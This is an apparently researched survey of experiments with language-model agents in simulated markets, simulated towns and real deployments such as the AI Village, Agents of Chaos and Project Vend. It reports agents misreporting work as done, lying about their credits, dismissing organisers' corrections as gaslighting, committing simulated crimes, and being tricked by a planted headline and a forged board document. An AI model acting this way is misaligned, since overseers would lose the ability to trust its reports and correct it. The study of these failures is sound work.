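Wang and Saxena first told each model that it held a single position, 300 shares in one company, and showed it recent prices and its profit or loss so far. The model could buy, sell or hold. The price change over the previous five minutes ranged from −6% to +6%, and the model either had just bought the shares or was already down 3%. Each model answered nine times for each combination.

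With no news, the three models behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in eight of nine answers when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had just taken the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then used these frequencies to simulate up to 800 agents. Each simulated agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as one popular open-source trading agent takes. It buys or sells at random, with the probabilities measured for its language model in similar conditions, without calling the model. When it sells, it sells everything in one order.

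The simulated market trades one stock for an hour, and the stock is worth $100 throughout. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price settles about $2.50 below $100, because value traders then buy 200 shares a second. In the simulation, this sale lowers the price by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares in five minutes lowers it by 9.2%, about as far as prices fell in the 2010 flash crash. Each order also moves the price more when the market has recently been volatile.

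### Crashes with no attacker

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. The small sale did not cause a crash by itself, but it did in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents in the market and in 94% with 300. It took more Gemini agents to produce similar rates, 58% with 600 and 92% with 800. Luna agents made no difference because they did not trade on price changes alone.

Arithmetic partly explains the jump between 200 and 300 DeepSeek agents. The value traders can absorb 400 shares a second before the price falls 5%, and the small sale already uses half of that. If 200 agents all sold within one four-minute cycle, they would add 250 shares a second, just enough for a crash, while 300 agents would add 375. In practice the agents don't all sell in the same cycle, but each sale lowers the price and makes the remaining agents more likely to sell. The branching ratio describes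 this chain reaction.

The agents also made the large crash worse. With 400 DeepSeek agents the price fell 17.3% instead of 9.2%, and with 800 it fell 23.7%. The 400 agents sold about two-thirds of their investors' shares at prices at least 5% below what the shares were worth. Their investors ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares. Those sales came to about 79,000 shares, roughly a third as many as the original seller sold. They lowered the price so much partly because of their timing. In one run they came near the end of the large sale and pushed the price from about $91 to $82.

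No agent in these runs malfunctioned. Selling a losing position in a falling market is a common way to limit losses. Testing one DeepSeek agent would show that it does this, but not how many such agents the market could have before their selling destabilized it.

These figures all rest on nine answers per market state, and some are more reliable than others. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the large crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between about 15.8% and 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the small sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%, so the 92% figure could easily be far off.

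### Why the exchange's pause can miss a crash

In 300 further runs, an attacker planted a false headline, and the standard exchange pause never started. Combining hard loss limits with an order freeze that needs no model call prevented both these crashes and the ones that began with falling prices.

Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule that pauses trading on exchanges, compares a price with its average over the previous five minutes, so it is suited to sudden collapses. The simulated agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. If a price falls steadily from $100 for four minutes, the average falls 40% as far, so the price must fall about 8% to be 5% below the average. Even then, value traders may push the price back up within the 15-second grace period and prevent the pause.

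The large sale was faster and did trigger the pause, on average twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pause limited the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without it. That was still a larger fall than in a market with no agents and no pause.

Wang and Saxena's order freeze is much more sensitive. It blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within one minute, roughly 0.2% in this market. An exchange could hardly halt all trading after so small a fall. False alarms are a drawback even when the freeze applies only to agents. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average and 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times.

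A hard limit is a bound that ordinary code enforces outside the model, so the agent cannot reason its way past it. In the simulation, the loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% on a full position. It differs in an important way from the stop-loss orders many investors use, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds.

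Stopping is a safer default for a trading agent than for the grants fund's project agents, because a trading agent that does nothing keeps its shares, while the project agents have suppliers who depend on their payments.

### How much depends on the set-up

Wang and Saxena also changed the simulation's assumptions one at a time. The table shows how far the price fell after the large sale.

| Version of the simulation | No agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
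|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle, from 1 to 10 minutes | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Agents split each sale into two orders | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Agents split each sale into four orders | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Equal mix of DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna agents | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor instead of one prompt | 9.2% | 14.1% |
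| Half as many value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |

Several of the more realistic versions have smaller crashes. Real agents don't all run on the same schedule, and a well-designed one would split a large order. Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time, so the table doesn't show the combined effect of different schedules, split orders and different models. With all three, agents might add very little to a crash.

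Faster agents made the crash much worse because they sold sooner as prices fell. This suggests that removing a four-minute delay, which developers usually treat as a flaw, could worsen a crash.

Prompting the agents to act as five different types of trader reduced the damage from DeepSeek agents but led Luna agents to cause flash crashes. The types included a buy-and-hold saver and a momentum trader, who buys when prices rise and sells when they fall. When 400 Luna agents all had the same neutral prompt, they never turned the small sale into a flash crash, but with the five types they did so in every run, because the momentum traders sold. A regulator therefore can't certify a model as safe for trading without knowing what its users will tell it to do.

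The simulation's treatment of human buyers is the hardest part to judge. Its value traders always know that the share is worth $100, and they never leave the market or run out of money. But in 2010, many buyers withdrew when they were most needed. The simulation also has no outside investors who hear about a bargain and arrive with new money. The first simplification makes the simulated market more stable than a real one, the second makes it less stable, and the simulation doesn't show which effect is larger.

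The agents are also simpler than real ones. They don't read company reports or remember earlier crashes. Wang and Saxena compared their method with live calls to a model, and the results matched closely, but they did this only for Luna and only after a false headline. They didn't make this comparison for the runs in which agents reacted to prices alone.

### Markets that stay calm

Language-model traders can also steady prices. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which each agent received a rough estimate of the asset's value. The true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents bought when the asset was cheap and sold when it was expensive.

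Wang and Saxena's agents had no independent estimate of value. They knew only recent prices and their own gains or losses, so a falling price could look like a reason to sell. The two studies also used different models and rules, but the missing estimate is probably the most important difference, because such an estimate gives an agent a reason to trade against the crowd.

The benefit disappears if the anchor loses its credibility. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the value figure was 25–30% too high. In markets with only language-model agents, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Each condition had only three runs, and some of the error came from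 agents following instructions, because the comments told them to use the lower value.

#### More capable models act more alike

Ross and colleagues also gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and value, then measured how similar the remaining behaviour was for each pair of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more similarly. Whether the two models came from the same developer made no significant difference.

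The correlation was so high that averaging any number of these models could cut the variance of the remaining behaviour by only about half. That corresponds to an r of about 0.48 in the formula for the effective number of judges, so any number of these traders would be equivalent to at most about 2.1 independent ones.

The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate comparisons. Some of the similarity could be good judgement, because the scenarios included analysts' views that capable models may all have interpreted correctly. The paper combines separate experiments on similarity and misleading comments to claim that better models can make markets riskier, but it did not test in any market run whether capability itself caused the instability.

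#### Comparisons with human traders

Other experiments found calm markets too. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) repeated a type of experiment in which people usually produce bubbles and crashes. The agents mostly kept prices near the asset's underlying value, and their final wealth varied less than people's. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding. The agents relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do, though explicit guidance could make them herd.

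Instructions strongly influence what agents do. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a market with dividends and a list of waiting orders, and assigned agents roles such as value investor, momentum trader and market maker. In one example, a speculator agent divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5% to value a share at $28. The price was $29, so the agent offered to sell at $29.50. Agents generally stuck to their assigned strategies even when they lost money. The market could produce bubbles or react too slowly to news, depending on the mix of roles.

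Too much caution can also stop a market from working. In a simulation by Vidler, all trading stopped when the agents were made even slightly averse to trading. A market in which every trader ran on Luna would have no buyers either, although Luna's refusal to sell in a falling market looks safe compared with DeepSeek's behaviour.

More capable models do not reliably make markets work better. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) used a classic design in which buyers and sellers call out prices until they agree. The smallest of three models produced the most efficient markets and the ones most similar to human markets. The paper also warns against treating high prices as proof of collusion, because language-model traders may settle above the competitive price without cooperating. That caution is fair for the pricing experiments with groups of agents, although in some of them the agents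 openly discussed fixing prices.

Simulations can use more varied traders. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) used 500 retail agents in one of its comparisons: 150 value investors, 150 momentum investors and 200 who traded on short-term signals. Each type received different information, and the prompts capped a trade at 50–70% of the agent's wealth. A crash test with a population like this would be more convincing than one in which every agent sells everything at once.

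### Agents that already trade

The retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. The 400 agents in their simulation would be less than 0.3% of that number, though it doesn't show how many accounts are active or which models they use. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same thinly traded share, whereas real accounts vary in size and can hold thousands of different shares. The risk is therefore easier to imagine for a small company that suddenly becomes popular than for a large one.

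Some of the conditions for similar behaviour exist. Wang and Saxena report that many people build their own trading agents with little programming experience and use the same few free data sources. Of the 15 published designs they reviewed, 12 originally ran on models from the GPT-4 family. Seven came with code, none of which enforced a loss limit outside the model.

Agents are also starting to trade riskier products. In July 2026 Robinhood announced that all its US customers could let an agent trade options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Investors often combine two options so that one limits the loss on the other. In Wang and Saxena's example, an agent that left out the protective option would raise the largest possible loss from $400 to $9,900.

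#### What regulators said in 2026

The Bank of England became more worried about AI in financial markets within about a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

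The best-known warning came on 30 June, when Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, spoke to central bankers in Portugal. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reports her concern that agents could amplify volatility if they all react in the same way. According to Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, she also said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it would probably be unrealistic to have a person approve every action. This was a change for the Bank, which had long maintained that existing rules were enough.

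Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee raised similar concerns that month when they sent the SEC chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by trading agents. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The Bank is now working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to study whether agents herd. The Hong Kong news report *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (信報財經新聞) says the work includes circuit breakers and emergency switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. A market-wide halt needs a threshold high enough that ordinary falls don't trigger it, so it might come too late to stop selling like that in Wang and Saxena's simulation.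 A freeze on agents alone could start sooner, but brokers would need to know which orders came from agents. They can tell easily when agents have their own accounts, but less easily when a customer connects a home-made agent to an ordinary account.

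## Long-running simulated societies with their own laws

In the simulated markets, researchers set the rules and the agents only traded. In Emergence World, a simulated town that the startup Emergence AI introduced in May 2026, agents also write the laws, do the town's work and vote on whose work deserves payment. This makes it the closest published test of a closed loop that runs a whole society. People designed the town and wrote its first constitution but did not govern it.

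Earlier simulated societies ran for less time and had only informal norms. In 2023, Stanford researchers built Smallville, a small town of language-model agents that had memories, made plans and formed believable relationships. Its runs covered at most a week of simulated time. A year later, Project Sid placed up to about 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft, where within four hours they took up different jobs, set up taxes and spread a religion.

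### How the town works

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 places, live news and New York's weather. Each of its ten agents has a role, such as scientist or resource strategist, and more than 120 tools. Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agent should get a grant.

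Any of the ten agents can propose a law, which passes if seven approve, including the proposer. An AI administrator then carries it out, which can mean amending the constitution, adding a tool or removing a resident.

Emergence AI ran five copies of the town for up to 15 days and changed only the underlying model. The mixed town had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Most figures in the table come from the company's online summary, *Emergence World*. The proposal counts for Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Gizmodo.

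| Model | Crimes | Alive at the end | Lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 26 proposals, 27% rejected |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | Two proposals, no votes |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | The most votes, with approval near 55% |

The company's paper and its summary differ on the number of crimes in the mixed town. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, so the summary probably includes some acts that the paper leaves out.

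### Laws that nobody enforced

Riethmüller remarks in *Research simulation* that Grok's agents passed laws diligently and then ignored them. They had little reason to obey, since reporting a crime at the town's police station had no effect. The instructions listed punching as one way to restore "influence", a need that every agent had to keep up, and then added that violence was criminal. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations as one of the methods. The crime figures therefore show which models misbehaved when the simulation encouraged it.

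Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, came closest to an independent replication. They rebuilt the software that runs the town from the released prompts and logs, because Emergence AI has not published it. Their version used a newer Grok model, had 39 tools, and ran for two or three simulated days at a time. They adjusted it until the agents turned violent, as in the original, so their results can't confirm how violent Grok's agents naturally are.

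Towns with identical rules can differ widely. In the first study, one town without enforcement had 33 crimes and seven survivors. Two others had four crimes between them, but only five of their 20 agents survived. The agents died because they ran out of energy, and some still had credits when they stopped recharging. Hyland-Wood and colleagues think Grok's agents in the original town died the same way. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, puts Grok's crimes and extinction together in the headline, so readers could easily assume that the crimes caused the extinction.

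Hyland-Wood and colleagues then added penalties for proven crimes. When agents could report a crime from anywhere, an offender typically committed another crime about one simulated hour after being penalized. One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Anchor has the role that calls for conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

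This is weaker evidence against punishment than it first appears, because a perfectly rational agent would still have committed crimes. By the team's rough estimate, an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence. A proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the average penalty was at most 69 points per crime. The team had also designed an alternative to punishment, which gave them an interest in the result, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

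In their last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town's courts. In some runs, that organisation cheated to protect its own agents. The other organisations' agents filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. They could have proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, but never did. Two days is a short time for agents to stop trusting a court, but they are unlikely to fix a broken one by continuing to appeal to it.

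### Lawmaking in place of work

Claude's agents passed twelve laws on their first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that research claims must be testable. They eventually added 32 articles to the constitution but created only one new tool, which they used six times. Under their instructions, an agent regained influence when its proposal was accepted, whether or not the law achieved anything. This encouraged the imbalance and made passing laws a proxy measure for improving the town.

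The mixed town is a clearer example of records that didn't match events. Its agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days on preparations, which included a welcome protocol, a law about the town's archives and a public letter to the newcomer. The grants fund could make the same mistake if its board agent saw a reading course marked "delivered" and began planning the advanced course.

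GPT-5-mini's agents made two proposals but did not vote on either, so they passed no laws. They also did not look after themselves, and all of them died within a week.

### Agreement and dissent

Emergence AI describes the 98% approval in Claude's town as a rubber stamp, even though the instructions had told agents to weigh each proposal critically and not to vote for everything. But the voting rule exaggerates how much the agents agreed. A law passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer, so the other three might never vote, and proposals averaged 5.7 votes. The town often made laws without hearing from about three of its ten agents, so the 98% figure can't show that all ten agreed.

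Claude's town also had the most confirmed lies, despite having no crimes. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' messages with the record of credits and confirmed 18 messages in which a Claude agent claimed to have no credits left, and often to be about to shut down, while it still had some. Many of these messages repeated the same claim to several agents, so they came from only a few episodes. Some similar messages may have been mistakes. One Grok agent had about 15 credits when it announced that it was dying and begged for one more, but it never recharged. If it had only been pretending to be poor, it would presumably have used its credits to stay alive.

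#### Assigning an opponent

An institution might try to get more dissent by giving one agent the job of opposing the others. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) tested something close to this in 40 assemblies that drafted constitutions for AI agents. A single model played every member of each assembly, and half of the assemblies included an adversary called the Hegemon. The Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions with one of the six model families, but voted for every provision with two others.

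In those two families, the model playing the Hegemon made cooperative proposals from the start, so group pressure can't explain its failure to play the part. Before relying on an evaluator whose job is to object, the grants fund would need to check that it does sometimes object.

The constitutions also guaranteed more than they could enforce. Of 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence, only 18 specified who could make that decision. Others required due process but named no court. Only 13 of the 40 constitutions had provisions about humans. This suggests that agents will leave people out of their laws unless asked to include them, but it doesn't show hostility, because the instructions had described people as visitors at most.

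#### Laws that run themselves

Agents can also be too reluctant to pass a law. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave groups of five agents a shared lake and let them write laws as computer programs that took effect automatically if a majority voted for them. Across eight models, agents approved only 531 of 2,171 proposals, or 24%.

Each of the five agents needed seven fish per round, or 35 in total. After each round, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake with a capacity of 100 could therefore supply 50 fish per round indefinitely. In the harshest version, capacity fell to 56, so the lake could supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents. The group could then avoid starvation only by drawing on savings or expelling a member.

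When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 75% of runs with lawmaking and 52.5% without it. That difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the figures were 2.5% and zero. Agents often proposed expelling someone but nearly always voted against it. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate in the harshest version to 15%. A stocked treasury raised it to 27.5%, as did more time to reason.

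Rehm found that changing when the same expulsion law would apply had a large effect on the vote. When the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, 8% of voters approved. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so that the preview named nobody, 55% approved. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so they had noticed it. In the grants fund, a rule that closes weak projects next year might pass easily even if the agents would reject closing a particular project today.

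A single sentence also changed whether agents would sacrifice themselves. In the harshest version, 91% approved their own expulsion after a reminder of their duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. Emergence AI calls it a milestone that an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Because one sentence can change agents' votes this much, Mira's vote is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

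### Whether bad behaviour spreads

Emergence AI argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the all-Claude town. It suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its neighbours. This is plausible, since agents in short experiments often copy a majority, but the evidence for it here is weak.

In the mixed town, the two Claude agents committed three offences in 8,168 actions, all of them by one agent, Kade. After a Gemini agent called Flora burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Retaliation explains this at least as well as a new norm does, and nobody in Claude's own town had burned anything down. Kade took 1,826 actions in Claude's own town. At its mixed-town rate, it would have committed only about 1.3 offences there, so a clean record could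 easily have been chance.

Sonnet 4.6 agents behaved badly among their own copies in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, so their peaceful record in Emergence World depended partly on the situation.

The Grok agents showed a larger change in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them. However, the mixed town's three Grok agents had a different mix of roles from Grok agents overall, and none had the role that calls for conflict. Two Gemini agents committed 91% of the mixed town's crimes, which suggests that the model also mattered a great deal. Yet a third Gemini agent had the conflict role and committed only three offences, while Grok agents in that role committed most of the crimes in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' towns.

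An agent's model, role and neighbours all seem to matter, but researchers can't separate their effects by running one mixed town. They would need to try each model in each role, keep the other residents the same and repeat every arrangement many times.

### Whether societies have tipping points

Emergence AI also claims that agent societies reach tipping points where coordination either emerges fully or collapses at once, perhaps too quickly for people to intervene. Akkil and colleagues are more hopeful. They found that the towns in the same runs had visibly diverged within the first week, so early warnings might be possible.

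Five towns are too few to establish a tipping point, especially as the researchers assigned labels such as "collapse" and "stable deliberative governance". Agents may also die out suddenly without having any effect on one another. If ten agents start with the same energy and credits and all forget to recharge, they will die at about the same time, so a steady rate of neglect could look like a sudden social collapse.

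It is also unclear why crime levelled off in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the residents may have developed some restraint. The company's summary says that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes or suffer them.

Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that its general outcome stayed the same, but the published figures come from one representative run per town. They decline to make causal claims about the models. They chose cheaper models to limit costs, and ran Grok without its reasoning mode. Developers have since released far more capable models, and agents running on those might recharge more reliably. In Rehm's experiment, turning on extended reasoning greatly improved survival in the harshest version, so some of the deaths in Emergence World may reflect how little reasoning the agents did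 before acting.

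## What deployed agents have done with little supervision

The residents of Emergence World had only imaginary credits to spend. Since 2025, other agents, supervised by a few people, have had real email accounts, bank cards and employees. In almost every case, people still held at least one of the three roles of setting the goals, doing the work and judging the results.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, runs a group of agents called the AI Village. Each agent has its own computer and a memory file, and they all share a group chat. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich, who followed the daily runs as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by mid-2026 it had 27 agents working eight hours a day.

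The organisers usually set a goal for one to three weeks, such as opening an online shop or reducing global poverty. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that such open-ended goals can bring out behaviour that standard benchmarks miss. Every few weeks, the agents choose their own goals, which have included discussing philosophy with people and building a program that fetches NASA's picture of the day. The agents then do the work and decide when it is finished, although the organisers can still step in.

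#### How a summary becomes a fact

A language model can work only with the text in its context window, which is limited in size. A Village agent therefore starts each session by reading its memory file. After 40 actions it decides what to add to the file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a shorter version and continues from that. Doubts are more likely than conclusions to be lost in this process. For example, "I checked two of the five pages and they looked fine" could become "checked the pages" and later "pages verified".

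Caveats can disappear even if each summary is fairly good. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has about a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries. Kozobarich found that agents often catch mistakes within a session, because they can compare what they remember with their action logs. But if a claim has lost its caveat after several summaries, nothing in the memory file shows that the claim needs checking.

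Other agents can then build on the mistake. In the poverty project, agents made a website that tells people which benefits they can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents took the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved that to memory for use in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut its screening time by 90%. The grants fund could end up with similar claims even if no agent sets out to lie, because its board agent also relies on summaries of summaries.

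People could not always correct these mistakes. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them this, the agents took it as gaslighting and pointed to their logs, which showed only that they had searched. In a later history of the Village, one agent wrote that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

In a similar case, agents played a game in which some of them were secretly saboteurs. The group voted out an agent that had suffered a technical fault. An organiser explained the fault the next day, but the others let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the agent had lied about the fault. The agents weighed the organisers' corrections against their own records, as they would any other message. A human overseer may need a way to change those records directly.

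The group could also lose confidence in accurate records. During the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having admitted it. Another agent produced the time-stamped logs, but some agents could not find the message. The agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

#### Knowing when to stop

Agents without a clear measure of success also struggled to tell when they had finished. Given a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, they turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide network of buried time capsules, with environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard, in five minutes. In a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, they spent more effort proving the campaign was genuine than reaching donors, although rules against contacting strangers also limited their outreach.

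Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents expanded a constitution from 200 words to nearly 10,000 and spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Claude's agents in Emergence World also favoured writing laws. However, some Village agents stopped too early. Sonnet 4.5 kept promising progress and then quit 80 minutes before it had to. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

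### Reports of work that nobody had done

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own virtual machines (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. People set most of the tasks and judged the results, so the agents' role was only to do the work.

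In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One researcher asked someone else's agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she pressed it further and it checked twice that she agreed, Ash announced that it had reset the email account, which an evaluator reading only that announcement would have recorded as a success. In fact, Ash had disabled its own email program, which cut it off from its mail without reliably removing the secret.

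A purchasing agent that Andon Labs set up for about 25 journalists at Fortune made a similar mistake when it was busy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything the night before the journalists' conference, and the delivery arrived just in time. Missing goods would have been noticed by the day of the conference, but a false note in the grants fund could go unnoticed for much longer.

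Shapira and colleagues also report that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another and that agents passed on libellous claims. Kozobarich describes a case from the same study in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them, but both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have compromised. They then treated their agreement as extra confirmation, although the second check added nothing.

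The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples, and their set-up did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. That advice warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels.

The agents were also less independent than their permissions allowed. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for something to do, but the agents seldom used this to pursue a goal and usually asked people for detailed instructions. One agent that handled its email alone answered the same messages repeatedly because its instructions did not specify when to stop. Its owner needed several days to refine those instructions.

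#### Moltbook

It is hard to tell how much people direct the agents on Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit that admits only AI agents. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered within its first weeks. That figure doesn't show how many agents were active, how many belonged to the same person, or how many posts their owners had asked for or written themselves. If an agent starts a religion, for example, readers can't tell whether its owner told it to.

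In Shapira and colleagues' own study, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and Ash kept asking for instructions even after its owner told it to act autonomously. If the agents on Moltbook behaved similarly, much of what looked like a society of agents was people talking through them. The timing of posts could partly test this, since an agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, while posts prompted by a person will usually be irregular. The most direct evidence would be the owners' instructions, which don't appear on the site.

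### One agent managing another

In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The people who ran the project chose the goal, and their instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the agent to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

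Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive. Seymour Cash gave Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. Agents set the short-term goals, did most of the work and reviewed the results. People still approved every purchase and stocked the shelves, and customers decided whether to pay.

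| What changed after Cash arrived | Effect |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently | Cash refused over 100 and approved about eight times as many |

A shop gives up all the revenue from a sale when it grants a refund, but only part of it when it gives a discount. The fall in discounts is therefore a sign of good management only if refunds didn't rise enough to cancel the savings. If a shop replaces ten 20% discounts on $10 items with three full refunds, it gives up $30 instead of $20, even though it no longer gives discounts. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash.

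Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic attributes some of the trouble to their shared blind spots. Both liked the idea of a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Wall Street Journal reporters testing the system produced a fake document in which the board suspended Cash's powers. Claudius passed it on, Cash gave in, and everything in the machine became free.

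Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. A separate agent for custom clothing and other branded goods also did well, perhaps because its job didn't overlap with Claudius's. Weeks with losses became rare. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in overlapping steps, and its staff grew tired of pushing for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

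### Shops, a café and 15 websites

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune he didn't think people could do much better than the agent running the original machine. The more complicated businesses that followed have done worse.

A Claude-based agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months, $60,000 was left and revenue was well below the cost of running the AI, according to the SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's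 AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the remaining money would last less than eight months, although some of the early spending was probably one-off.

Accounts differ on how much the agent Luna decides. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that no human approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance, and that it goes to "the Board" when a tool breaks. SFGate's reporter writes that people have to approve any decision it makes. Perhaps they approve only the important ones. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

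The shop's staff also correct Luna informally. It keeps mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a coaster and asking an employee, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson sometimes ignores its requests to check the stockroom because he doesn't want to leave customers unattended. He calls Luna a "decent manager", but told IEEE Spectrum that he almost feels as if he runs the store. Without employees like him, the agent's errors would probably have done more harm.

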